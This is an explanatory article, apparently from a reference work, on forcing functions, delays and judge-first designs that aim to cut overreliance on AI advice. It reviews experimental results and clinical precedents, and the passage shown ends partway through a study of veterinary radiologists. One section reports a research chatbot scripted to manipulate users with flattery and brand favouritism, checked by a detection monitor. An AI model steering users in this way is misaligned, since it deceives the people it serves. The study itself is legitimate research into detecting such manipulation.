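# Delayed advice, time budgets and forcing functions against hurried acceptance of AI recommendations

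## What are delayed advice, time budgets and forcing functions, and what are they meant to prevent?

Delayed advice, time budgets and forcing functions are ways of designing software that gives a person a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system but leaves the final decision to that person. Such software might show a doctor a diagnosis beside a scan, or show a bank employee a predicted risk of default beside a loan application. Delayed advice changes when the recommendation appears, a time budget changes how long the person has for the case, and a forcing function adds a step that the person must complete before accepting the recommendation. All three leave the recommendation itself unchanged. Designers use them because people often accept a recommendation before they have thought about the case, and so accept wrong ones that they could have caught.

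Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, recorded this behaviour under a time limit. Their participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could open a chatbot beside each question. Hidden instructions made it sometimes give the right answer and sometimes the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale. In one experiment, 228 participants had 30 seconds per question. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time.

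The time limit was not the cause, since another 257 participants who had none followed the wrong answer 74.6% of the time. Some of them would have chosen the tempting answer even without the chatbot. In an earlier experiment in the same series, people who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right on questions where it was set to be correct and 31.5% where it was set to err. This is a harsh test because the chatbot errs on about half of the questions and always gives the intuitive wrong answer when it does. Most software in use is presumably right more often.

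Speed alone does not show that a decision was wrong. ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna (2023) answered that its software only matches the codes a physician submits with the diagnoses its policies cover, that this is neither AI nor an algorithm, and that the review takes place after treatment. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but finding out how many of the denials were mistaken would require knowing the right decision in each case.

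### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Research on automation has long treated the two as opposite failures, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse in 1997. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is a behavior, while trust is a feeling. A person with little trust in a program may still accept its answer to save time, and a change in timing might change what that person does without changing their trust.

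Some definitions of overreliance also include delegating a task that the person should have kept. Experiments on timing mostly use the narrower sense, which they can score. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), for example, measured overreliance as the percentage of wrong AI recommendations that the user's answer matched. This measure is convenient but slightly unfair, because a user who ignores the AI and makes the same mistake independently counts as having relied on it.

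An invented example shows how reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. A user decides 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and the AI recommends the right one in 80 of them. At first the advice appears with each case. Then the designer changes when the advice appears, and the user becomes more critical of it.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 76 | 70 |
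| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 14 | 8 |
| Overreliance | 14/20 = 70% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Underreliance | 4/80 = 5% | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| Right final answers | 76 + 6 = 82 | 70 + 12 = 82 |

Overreliance has fallen by 30 percentage points, but the user is exactly as accurate as before, because the new timing prevented six errors and also led the user to reject six correct recommendations.

The arithmetic holds generally for two-option tasks. Write *a* for the share of recommendations that are right, *o* for overreliance and *u* for underreliance. The share of right final answers is then

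*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

A one-point rise in underreliance therefore lowers decision accuracy *a*/(1 − *a*) times as much as a one-point fall in overreliance raises it. When the AI is right 80% of the time, the ratio is 4, which is why a 7.5-point rise in underreliance cancelled a 30-point fall in overreliance. At 95%, the ratio is 19. The more accurate the AI, the smaller the rise in underreliance needed to cancel the same fall in overreliance.

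After the change, the user rejects 12 more recommendations than before, six of them wrong and six right. If the user had picked those 12 at random from the 90 recommendations accepted earlier, about ten would have been right, and the score would have dropped to about 74. So the user did think, and picked out wrong advice far better than chance. Accuracy still did not improve, because in a two-option task it rises only if more than half of the additional rejections fall on wrong advice.

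When there are more than two options, a critical user can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose a different wrong answer. A chatbot's reply to an open question may also be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, which Ibrahim and colleagues raise as a problem for the older measures. Most of the experiments on timing avoid this problem by using tasks with a fixed list of answers.

### What the user sees

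Buçinca and colleagues built several of these designs into the same task screen, which makes them easy to compare. The user looks at a photograph of a meal and has to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something that tastes similar and contains fewer. They answer using two pull-down menus of about ten entries each. In the ordinary arrangement, AI-first, the program shows its list of recognised ingredients and its four best substitutions beside the photograph from the start, and explains how much carbohydrate each substitution would save and how similar it would taste.

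In the judge-first version, the same screen opens without the advice. The user works through both menus and records an answer before the suggestion and its explanation appear. The user may then revise or keep the first answer.

With an enforced wait, the user records nothing. They see the photograph of the meal and, in the space for the advice, a message that the AI is processing the image. The advice appears after 30 seconds. The AI in this experiment was a simulation that drew on a prepared table, so it didn't need that time for computation. The wait was meant to give the user time to consider the meal without advice. Other versions of the design show the advice immediately but keep the accept button inactive for a fixed time.

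With advice on demand, users see the AI's suggestion only if they press a button. The researchers expected this to be a light form of forcing, reasoning that people attend more closely to what they have asked for. They also had in mind earlier evidence that people can resist unsolicited advice when it contradicts their first idea. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments was, in effect, also advice on demand. Participants in the timed experiment opened it on about half of the questions and then mostly followed its suggestions, so having to click is evidently not a great obstacle to overreliance, although the experiment had no version with unrequested advice for comparison.

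A time budget divides a user's time among many cases, though the user may notice only that some cases stay open longer than others. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, give the example of a company whose software flags too many suspicious invoices for its team of experts to study each one at length. A budget might give every invoice the same number of seconds, or give more to those on which the AI reports low confidence. The recommendation is visible throughout.

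Papers use many names for these arrangements, and some are easy to misread. "Before" and "after" describe when the AI's answer comes relative to the person's judgment, so in an "AI-before" study the AI's answer comes first.

| Design | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| AI-first | one-step, AI-before, ex ante, first opinion |
| Judge-first | update, two-step, AI-after, ex post, second opinion |
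| Enforced wait | wait, delay, slow algorithm |
| Advice on demand | on demand, on request |
| Time budget | time allocation, resource allocation |

A "cognitive forcing function" is any step built into the moment of decision that interrupts quick acceptance and requires some thinking. Researchers have used the term for several entries in the table, including judge-first, enforced waits and advice on demand. It also covers steps that have little to do with timing, such as a checklist or a request to explicitly rule out one alternative.

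### From microwave doors to diagnosis

The term "forcing function" comes from the design of ordinary objects. Donald Norman, a cognitive psychologist, wrote about forcing functions in a 1988 book, and its later version, *The Design of Everyday Things, Revised and Expanded Edition*, discusses them under the heading "Constraints That Force the Desired Behavior". A microwave oven does not run while its door is open. Many cash machines return the card before releasing the money, because people tend to leave without the card once they have their money. Norman calls a device that enforces an order of actions an interlock. A lock-in keeps a person from leaving an operation too early, as when a program asks about unsaved work before it closes, and a lockout keeps people away from something dangerous. People do not always welcome such devices, and drivers disliked the interlocks that kept a car from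 starting until they had fastened their seat belts.

Hospitals readily adopted the idea. AHRQ PSNet's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2016), an entry on the US government's patient-safety site, recommends Norman's book as an introduction to the role of design in patient safety. Emergency medicine extended the idea from objects to thinking. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, Croskerry (2003) argued that most diagnostic errors in emergency departments arise from faulty thinking and that doctors can learn to interrupt it. His method was metacognition, or watching one's own reasoning as it happens. He distinguished universal, generic and specific strategies. Specific strategies target known pitfalls in clinical reasoning; for example, a doctor who has found one fracture makes a habit of looking for a second.

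Ten years later, in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) ranked forcing functions by strength. The strongest example is removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards, so that nobody there can inject it by mistake. Explicit "if this, then that" rules are weaker, and mere encouragement is weakest. Cognitive forcing functions, according to them, depend on the clinician consciously applying the extra step. That makes them considerably weaker than the microwave door, since a tired doctor can forget the step.

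The evidence for cognitive forcing strategies from medical trials is modest. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2015), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, assigned 191 medical students on an emergency rotation to training in these strategies or to a control group. In cases with two correct diagnoses, 54% of the trained students and 48% of the control group identified the second, a difference that chance could easily explain. In cases designed to suggest a common diagnosis when an uncommon one was correct, 45% of each group found the right answer. The control group had only 46 members, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites this failure alongside some successes, including a mnemonic checklist that improved medical students' diagnoses in written cases,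 and describes the record as mixed.

But after training, people have to remember a step on their own, whereas software can put it in front of them. Buçinca and colleagues saw this opportunity in 2021 and applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. Repeated experiments had by then given disappointing results for explanations shown beside each recommendation, which designers had hoped would let users spot the bad ones. The 2021 study kept the explanations unchanged but made people engage with them. In a first test with 199 crowdworkers, this reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

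Forcing functions regained some of the strength of Norman's original idea when they were applied to AI advice. A judge-first screen is a true interlock, because the advice does not appear until the user enters an answer. But while a microwave's interlock ensures that the door is shut, this one ensures only that the user enters something, not that they think about it. Users can pick the first item in the menu to make the advice appear, or spend a 30-second delay on their phones. Whether they think depends on why people skip thinking in the first place, and the several accounts of this make different predictions.

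### Why timing could matter

The oldest account is anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1974 that people who see a possible answer start from it and adjust too little. Adjusting takes effort, and people stop at the first answer that seems plausible, which is still too close to where they started. Lieder and colleagues later described stopping early as a reasonable trade of some accuracy for time. Rastogi and colleagues applied anchoring to AI advice, treating the AI's answer as the anchor and the rate of agreement as the measure of its influence. If they are right, more time should help even when the recommendation has been on screen from the start, because the user can adjust further away from it. Time budgets are based on this prediction.

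They also write the pull of the anchor as a weight in Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a two-option case, the odds a person gives to the AI's answer are

odds = *E*^α × *R*^β × *P*^γ,

where *E* is the strength with which the facts of the case favour that answer, *R* the strength of the recommendation as evidence, and *P* the person's leaning beforehand. Someone without bias has all three exponents at 1. Take an AI that is right 80% of the time, so that *R* is 0.8/0.2 = 4, a person with no prior leaning, so that *P* is 1, and facts that speak six to one against the AI, so that *E* is 1/6. The odds come to 4/6, and the person rightly overrides the recommendation. An anchored person has β above 1. With β at 1.5 the recommendation counts as 8 instead of 4, the odds become 8/6, and the same person with the same facts accepts. The formula treats the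 facts and the recommendation as independent evidence, which is generous, since the AI computed its recommendation from those very facts. It also describes a bias without explaining it. But it shows how an anchored user can look at strong contrary evidence, understand it, and still go along.

A different explanation is that the user has nothing to test the advice against. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who wait for a recommendation form their own hypothesis and then check whether the AI's explanation supports it. People who see the advice at once have no hypothesis to compare with the explanation, so they believe it easily. On this view, the order of events matters more than the total time. A twenty-second wait should help if it comes before the advice but do little if it comes after. Judge-first should also work better than an enforced wait of equal length, because a user who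 has to record an answer will almost always form a hypothesis, unless they click at random, while a user who only waits may not.

Another explanation for hurried acceptance is that people avoid mental effort. Much of the literature puts this in terms of dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2. System 2 takes more effort, so people use it sparingly. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a recent analysis of more than 100 studies, in which Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Applied to AI advice, the theory holds that users act on a general impression of how good the AI is instead of examining each recommendation, and that they may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of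 competence.

Shaw and Nave build on the division into two systems but concede that it is simplistic, and psychologists such as Melnikoff and Bargh have objected that the supposed marks of the fast system (speed, lack of intention, lack of awareness) do not reliably occur together. Fast thinking can also be sound. An experienced radiologist applies much of their knowledge within a second or two, and a delay designed to suppress hasty judgment could hold up a good one. A simpler version of the account, without the two systems, survives these objections. Checking takes effort, and people often judge that it is not worth the trouble. They may be right, since in the 100-case example a user who accepts every recommendation unread gets 80 answers right and a user who weighs each case gets 82.

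If people accept advice to save effort, extra time alone should achieve little, because a user who does not want to check will wait out the delay and accept. The puzzle experiments suggest this, since people without a time limit followed wrong advice as often as people with 30 seconds. That result is also hard to square with the anchoring account, but it does not settle the matter, because an enforced delay is not quite the same as permission to take longer. Rewards, however, should help. In another of their experiments, Shaw and Nave paid participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after each question whether they had been right. Those participants overrode the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in a control group. They received both payment and feedback, so the two effects cannot be separated, and they still followed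 more than half of the wrong answers.

The last account predicts harm in the form of underreliance. A person who has recorded an answer may feel committed to it and defend it against better advice. This is anchoring again, with the person's own first answer as the anchor. In the formula above, it appears as a γ greater than 1, which Rastogi and colleagues identify with confirmation bias. Suppose the facts are evenly balanced, the person leans three to one against the AI's answer, and the recommendation again counts as 4. Without bias, the odds favoring the AI's answer are 4/3 and the person switches. With γ at 2, the leaning counts as nine to one, the odds fall to 4/9, and the person keeps the first answer, perhaps wrongly. The account applies most to judge-first, where the first answer is on record, and less to an enforced wait, where a user can drop a private hunch without contradicting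 anything.

Several of these causes may well operate at once in the same person on the same case. A fall in overreliance under a judge-first design doesn't show which of them caused it, because a user who is testing a hypothesis and a user who is merely stubborn will both reject more wrong advice. The user testing a hypothesis should still accept most correct advice, while the stubborn user will reject even correct advice whenever it differs from the answer they already gave.

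## Do cognitive forcing designs reduce errors?

An experiment on forcing has to measure responses to correct and incorrect advice separately, because users who test advice and users who merely resist it differ in how they treat correct recommendations. In their 2021 meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues reported how people answered when the AI was wrong and overall, so readers can calculate by subtraction how people answered when it was right.

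### The 2021 experiment

The researchers recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, each with a different screen design. The first question in each block was practice, so 12 per block counted. The session took 15 minutes on average and paid $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each of three batches of participants.

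Two of the designs showed the advice from the start. One gave the AI's suggestion with its explanation, and the other added a confidence percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. The researchers intended three more designs as cognitive forcing: advice on demand, judge-first and the 30-second wait. For comparison, some people completed a block with no AI.

The simulated AI was right about nine of the 12 meals. In the other three, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which had few. Given a plate of salmon, rice and green beans, for example, it might leave the rice off its list and recommend replacing the beans. Simulating the AI let the researchers choose how often it erred and in what way. It also meant a user could catch every error by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph.

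Before the analysis, the researchers removed 49 people who, in more than 55% of their answers, had chosen an ingredient that was not on the plate. None of the 49 had answered anything correctly. The researchers also removed 12 people who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not report, which left 199. Excluding people who click at random is normal practice, but it makes forcing look slightly more effective than it would be in a workplace, because a forcing step does not help such people.

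The table gives the results in percent. For the group without AI, "AI wrong" refers to the meals for which the other groups received wrong advice. The figures marked "about" are derived from the others.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient found, all meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Right ingredient found, AI wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Right ingredient found, AI right | about 40 | about 72 | about 67 |
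| Agreed with the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64 | 48 |
| Whole answer right, all meals | 17 | 35 | 33 |
| Whole answer right, AI wrong | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| Whole answer right, AI right | about 17 | about 46 | about 41 |
| Agreed with the AI's whole wrong answer | – | 30 | 26 |

Forcing clearly helped people find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. The share who did so rose from 8% with the plain designs to 27%, while agreement with the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 64% to 48%. The share who chose some third ingredient hardly changed (27% and 26%), so the people who stopped following the AI mostly found the right answer. But people who had no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals. Wrong advice had lowered accuracy with the plain designs by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered a little under half of that.

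The results are weaker for the whole answer, which includes the replacement. Under wrong advice, forcing raised the share of right answers from 3% to 9%, a statistically significant gain. Overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. These overreliance rates are much lower than the 64% and 48% for the ingredient alone because an answer had to match the AI in both menus to count. Many people evidently removed the ingredient the AI had named but picked a different replacement. In the plain designs, 68% of the answers to wrong advice were wrong but did not match the AI's.

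Across all the meals, forcing did not improve accuracy, although the researchers had predicted that it would. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another, but this is weak evidence that they work equally well. The number of answers in the analysis implies only about 44 people per design, each of whom saw three wrong recommendations, so a sizeable advantage for one design could have gone undetected.

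### How much correct advice did forcing cost?

If forcing helped on the wrong recommendations and accuracy overall stayed the same, something must have gone down. The paper gives no separate accuracy for meals on which the AI was right, but a little arithmetic recovers it approximately. Write *p* for the share of ingredients found over all meals, *w* for the share found when the AI was wrong, and *r* for the share found when it was right. Three of every 12 recommendations were wrong, so

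*p* = 0.25*w* + 0.75*r*, and therefore *r* = (*p* − 0.25*w*)/0.75.

When the recommendation was right, people's success rate works out to (56 − 2)/0.75 = 72% with the plain designs and (57 − 6.75)/0.75 = 67% with the forcing designs. In 100 such meals, people using the forcing designs therefore found about five more ingredients in the 25 meals with wrong recommendations and about four fewer in the 75 with right ones.

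The drop from 72% to 67% is an estimate from rounded averages that a statistical model had already adjusted. The overall averages have standard errors of about two points each, so chance could produce a drop of this size. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also read the experiment as showing that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions, though Buçinca and colleagues do not report testing this. The experiment does show that the large gain on wrong advice did not produce a detectable gain overall.

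Some of the lost answers may come from users of the on-demand design who never pressed the button and so never saw the correct advice. It would be more worrying if users of the judge-first design saw a correct suggestion and rejected it. The published averages pool the three designs, so they can't be used to separate these two cases.

With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the ratio *a*/(1 − *a*) introduced earlier is 3, so losing five points on right advice cancelled about 15 of the 19 points gained on wrong advice. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would have led to about two more correct ingredients per 100 meals when the AI was wrong, and between four and five fewer when it was right. They might have behaved differently, though, since people who notice that an AI is usually right may reject less of its advice.

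All the groups did worse than the AI alone. Accepting every suggestion unread would have identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, compared with 56% and 57% for the people who decided for themselves. Even with plain explanations, users missed the right ingredient in more than a quarter of the meals for which the AI had just named it. Underreliance therefore reduced accuracy in this task at least as much as overreliance did, and a design that addresses only overreliance could not have closed the gap.

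### Forcing and the effort of checking

Why did forcing help with the ingredient and do so little for the replacement? One plausible answer is that only the ingredient was easy to check. A user who looked at the photograph could see that the rice was missing from the AI's list. The replacement was another matter. The researchers scored the flavour similarity of two ingredients from a database of flavour molecules, as

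*F* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

where *A* and *B* are the sets of molecules in the two ingredients. The score is the number of molecules they share divided by the number found in either. The correct replacement was the one with the best combination of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction, averaged in a way that gives a high result only when both are high. Nobody can work that out from a picture of a dinner. When the AI had missed the main ingredient, its list of substitutions was also for the wrong food, so a user who spotted the mistake had to choose the replacement unaided. About a third of those users chose correctly, roughly the same proportion as among people who had no AI at all.

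The comparison between the two menus is an interpretation after the fact, which the experiment was not designed to test. But it is consistent with the cost-benefit version of the effort account that Vasconcelos and colleagues propose, in which people weigh the work of checking against what they stand to gain.

A rough calculation shows how the theory works. Suppose a correct answer is worth 20 cents to the user, the AI is right 75% of the time, and a check catches half of the AI's errors. Checking then gains the user, on average,

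0.25 × 0.5 × 20 = 2.5 cents per case.

Users will accept the AI's recommendation if checking it takes more effort than the expected gain of 2.5 cents is worth. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the expected gain falls to half a cent, which is too little to justify almost any effort. A correct answer was worth even less in the meal experiment, because participants received flat pay and only the best performer in each batch received a bonus.

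Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest viewing cognitive forcing as a change in the effort and time needed to check or accept the AI's advice. A judge-first screen requires users to do much of the work before they see the advice, so they can no longer save effort by skipping it. Comparing their own answer with the AI's then takes only a moment. A 30-second wait removes the time saved by accepting quickly. Advice on demand requires one extra click to see the advice.

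None of these steps makes the recommendation easier to check. When the evidence is in front of the user, making them pause to look at it may be enough. When checking the advice takes as much work as solving the problem, a forced step can at best get the user to solve the problem, so its value depends on how good the user's own answer is. If the user could not solve the problem even with unlimited time to think, the step produces only a guess, which is no basis for overruling the AI.

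Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effort account with mazes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that crowdworkers had to find the correct exit from mazes at three levels of difficulty, with an AI suggesting an exit. Some saw no explanation, some received written turn-by-turn directions, which a person has to trace through the maze, and others saw the AI's path drawn in red. In one of the easiest versions, the path turned from red to blue where it hit a wall, so a user could spot a bad answer from the colour alone. The written directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty.

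Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, summarise the whole series of five studies with 731 participants. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. This helps explain their disappointing record, since many give the user more to read without making errors easier to see. It also gives designers an alternative to forcing. If a clearer display makes errors obvious, users may catch them without a wait or lock.

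Some studies of explanations can hide this problem because they ask participants to predict an AI's output from its explanation, instead of making a decision with its help. Predicting the output requires reading the explanation, so the task acts as a strong forcing function. Buçinca and colleagues argue that such studies will therefore give more optimistic results than real decisions, in which people can ignore the explanation.

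### Partial explanations and questions

If forcing works by making people think, a partial explanation might work better than a full one, because the user has to fill in the missing part. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In the first, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network of points joined by lines that are each labelled with a length. In the second, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

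Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This result fits poorly with the idea that withholding information makes people engage. The effort account explains it more easily. To check that a path is the shortest, a person has to add up its numbers and compare the total with other routes, and a fuller explanation presumably leaves less of that work to do. A partial explanation may still make people think harder than a full one, but the extra thought doesn't help them if an easier check would have exposed the same error.

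Task difficulty also mattered. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) writes that participants engaged with the forcing step when they felt able to reason about the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the suggestion. He connects this with the cost-benefit account. This is a problem for designers, because people may most want an adviser on the cases they find hardest, where they are least likely to engage with a forcing step. People also misjudge their own ability, so some will engage confidently and get the answer wrong.

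The tasks so far had one correct answer. People now often use AI to produce long drafts, and the program may first show a plan of the steps it will take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing at the planning stage with 214 participants who completed writing tasks with AI help. A typical task was to analyse a long set of product reviews, for which the system produced a plan and a draft. Some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before judging whether the draft was ready.

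One group was asked to identify the plan's unstated assumptions. A plan for summarising reviews might assume that the most frequent complaint is the most serious. A second group was asked how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a control group answered neither. These questions come closer to direct criticism of the advice than anything in the 2021 experiment, whose three designs changed only when the suggestion appeared. None of them required users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the earlier work that way.

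Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumption questions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. They conclude that a forcing step for writing plans should target argument analysis rather than hypothesis testing. They also warn that combining several forcing steps may be ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although those questions were less effective at reducing overreliance.

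A plan has some advantages over a draft as the place for a forcing step. It is shorter, and a mistaken approach may be easier to see in it than in several pages of fluent text. But an open writing task has nothing like the rice missing from the list, so a participant can name an assumption, decide that it is reasonable, and continue without any way to find out whether it was.

Phrasing the AI's assessment as a question has also had some success. In a 2023 study of logical reasoning by Danry and colleagues, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues discuss, people distinguished sound from unsound reasoning better when the system asked them a question than when it gave them an explanation or no feedback. A well-chosen question can direct attention to the weak step in an argument, so it may reduce the effort of checking even though it requires some. The questions about writing plans left people to find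 the weak step themselves.

### Biased advice and manipulative chatbots

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study in which cognitive forcing clearly failed. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2026) tested three forcing interventions with 373 participants who assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases using biased AI recommendations. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the three reduced the influence of the bias, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition, meaning those who take little pleasure in effortful thinking.

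The failure fits the effort account but does not prove it. Whether a patient will become violent is a prediction that the user cannot verify from the file, whereas a photograph can show whether there is rice on a plate. Bias is also harder to catch than an isolated error. Recommendations that somewhat overstate the risk for one group of patients may each look reasonable, and the pattern shows only when many cases are compared, which a user who pauses over a single file cannot do. The user may also share the bias, in which case a first judgment made without the AI would agree with the biased recommendation and seem to confirm it.

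Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear benefit from forcing in an experiment of their own, which dealt with manipulation by a chatbot. Their 150 participants planned a trip and did research for a work presentation in conversation with an AI that tried to steer them at set points, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation for such attempts. There were five groups of 30:

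| Group | What participants received | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 71.7% |
| Warning | An alert when the program detected steering | 53.7% |
| Warning with forcing | The alert, and a request for a written response | 63.0% |
| Briefing | An explanation of the tactics beforehand | No significant reduction |
| Briefing with forcing | The explanation and a drafting exercise | No significant reduction |

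Only the simple warning lowered compliance significantly. Compliance in the group that had to write a response was between that of the control and warning groups, and did not differ significantly from either. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the written response added anything to the warning, and does not show whether it did harm. With groups of 30, the experiment could detect medium-sized differences but would miss small ones.

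The researchers suggest that composing a reply used up attention that participants needed for examining the chatbot's message. They did not measure attention or effort, so this is a guess, but it points to a drawback that the single-decision experiments could hardly detect. A question about a meal ends once the person answers it, whereas in a conversation the forced step competes with the person's task and may recur a few messages later. The participants also had little reason to resist, since none of them would have to stay in the hotel they chose.

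Unlike the forcing designs in the meal experiment, the warning indicated when to be suspicious. A judge-first screen or a wait applies to good and bad advice alike and leaves the user to find the errors. A warning that is usually accurate does part of the checking for them, but its value depends on the detector's accuracy. The detector in this experiment agreed with the scripted positions of the manipulative messages about 80% of the time during the study, down from 92% in the test the researchers had used to select it.

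### Diagnosis without AI

Researchers have tested forcing functions in trials of medical diagnosis that involved no AI advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that forcing functions such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which the team stops to reconsider, improve diagnostic accuracy more than teaching clinicians about common errors does.

The trial by Sherbino and colleagues tested only the teaching of cognitive forcing strategies and found no detectable benefit. It is therefore weak evidence against software that requires a second look.

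The choice of cases affects what such trials can show. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, designed a randomised trial that counted diagnostic errors on written cases intended to induce bias, with volunteers from the United Kingdom, Ireland and North America. Sherbino and colleagues had likewise used cases in which the obvious diagnosis was wrong. Misleading cases efficiently test whether a forcing step can prevent errors, because each case is likely to produce one. But a test made up only of such cases can't show whether reconsidering also leads doctors to abandon correct diagnoses, which is a risk in ordinary practice, where many first impressions are correct.

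Errors in the trials can also have two different causes. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that diagnostic errors very often come from bias and poor synthesis of information, and less from missing knowledge. In those cases, a pause gives the doctor a chance to put together facts they already have. But a student who has never learned about an uncommon disease will not think of it, however long the pause. We cannot tell from the scores in the Sherbino trial how many of the students who missed the uncommon diagnosis would have recognised it if someone had named it. Asking participants afterwards whether they knew the disease would help to separate the errors that forcing could have prevented from those it could not.

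## Should people judge first and see the AI's advice second?

The 2021 meal experiment pooled its judge-first design with two others, so its averages can't isolate the effect of recording a first answer. Later experiments directly compared judging first with seeing the AI's advice first, and several recruited doctors or other specialists. Radiologists and forensic examiners already had versions of the same idea.

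### Precedents in radiology and forensic science

Computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious spots on a scan, spread through American mammography in the 2000s. Radiologists were supposed to use it as a "second reader", examining the images unaided and forming an opinion before switching on the marks and looking again at any marked spots they had passed over. They could add a finding because of a mark, but were not supposed to drop one because a mark was absent. This rule protects against tumours that the software misses, as long as the radiologist has seen them, but not against false marks, which the radiologist still has to dismiss one by one.

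Forensic examiners have a related practice called linear sequential unmasking. They study the physical evidence first and receive background information later, and only if it is relevant to their task. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025), in *A Forensic Science-Based Model*, trace the practice to the work of cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror. Dror asked fingerprint experts to compare a print from a crime scene with a suspect's print. They declared a match more often when the referral mentioned that a witness had placed the suspect at the scene, although the witness's account had no bearing on whether the prints matched.

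The method began with DNA, fingerprints and firearms, and Dror and a colleague later extended it to other expert decisions. DiCiro and Sreenivasan want psychiatrists and psychologists who assess defendants to adopt it too. An evaluator would read the arrest reports and clinical records before the conclusions of earlier evaluators, because someone who has seen an old diagnosis may look for signs that support it. DiCiro and Sreenivasan concede that some files cover decades of treatment, and that it may be impossible to say which order would bias the reader least.

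A court hears both the witness and the fingerprint expert, so if the witness's story has influenced the expert, the court counts the same evidence twice. The expert's independence is therefore useful even if knowing the story would have made the expert right slightly more often. A doctor with an AI adviser, by contrast, usually has to combine the two opinions personally, moments after committing to one of them. The AI's recommendation is also evidence about the case, and sometimes better evidence than the doctor's own opinion. Judging first makes the person's initial opinion independent, but this is useful only if the person then combines the two opinions well.

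### Early experiments with crowdworkers

Green and Chen (2019) ran one of the first direct tests. Crowdworkers used a risk score to help predict how criminal defendants and loan applicants would behave, and some entered their own prediction before seeing the score. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, describe the gain in predictive performance from predicting first as marginal. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance between the two orders.

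Small effects are unsurprising in this kind of task. A crowdworker who has never assessed a defendant knows little that isn't already included in the risk score, so shielding their first opinion from the score has little benefit. Specialists should have more knowledge worth protecting, but they may also hold on to a first opinion more firmly, and a new screen can disrupt their working habits.

### Veterinary radiologists

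Fogliato and colleagues tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs. For every X-ray, they recorded whether each of 33 possible findings was present, how likely it was, and whether they would want a colleague's opinion. The AI gave a confidence percentage for each finding, and a red triangle flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight answered for all 33 findings, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could revise their answers.

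The researchers scored answers against the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the same images earlier. They chose images on which those radiologists had disagreed a lot, because anchoring should be clearest on hard cases.

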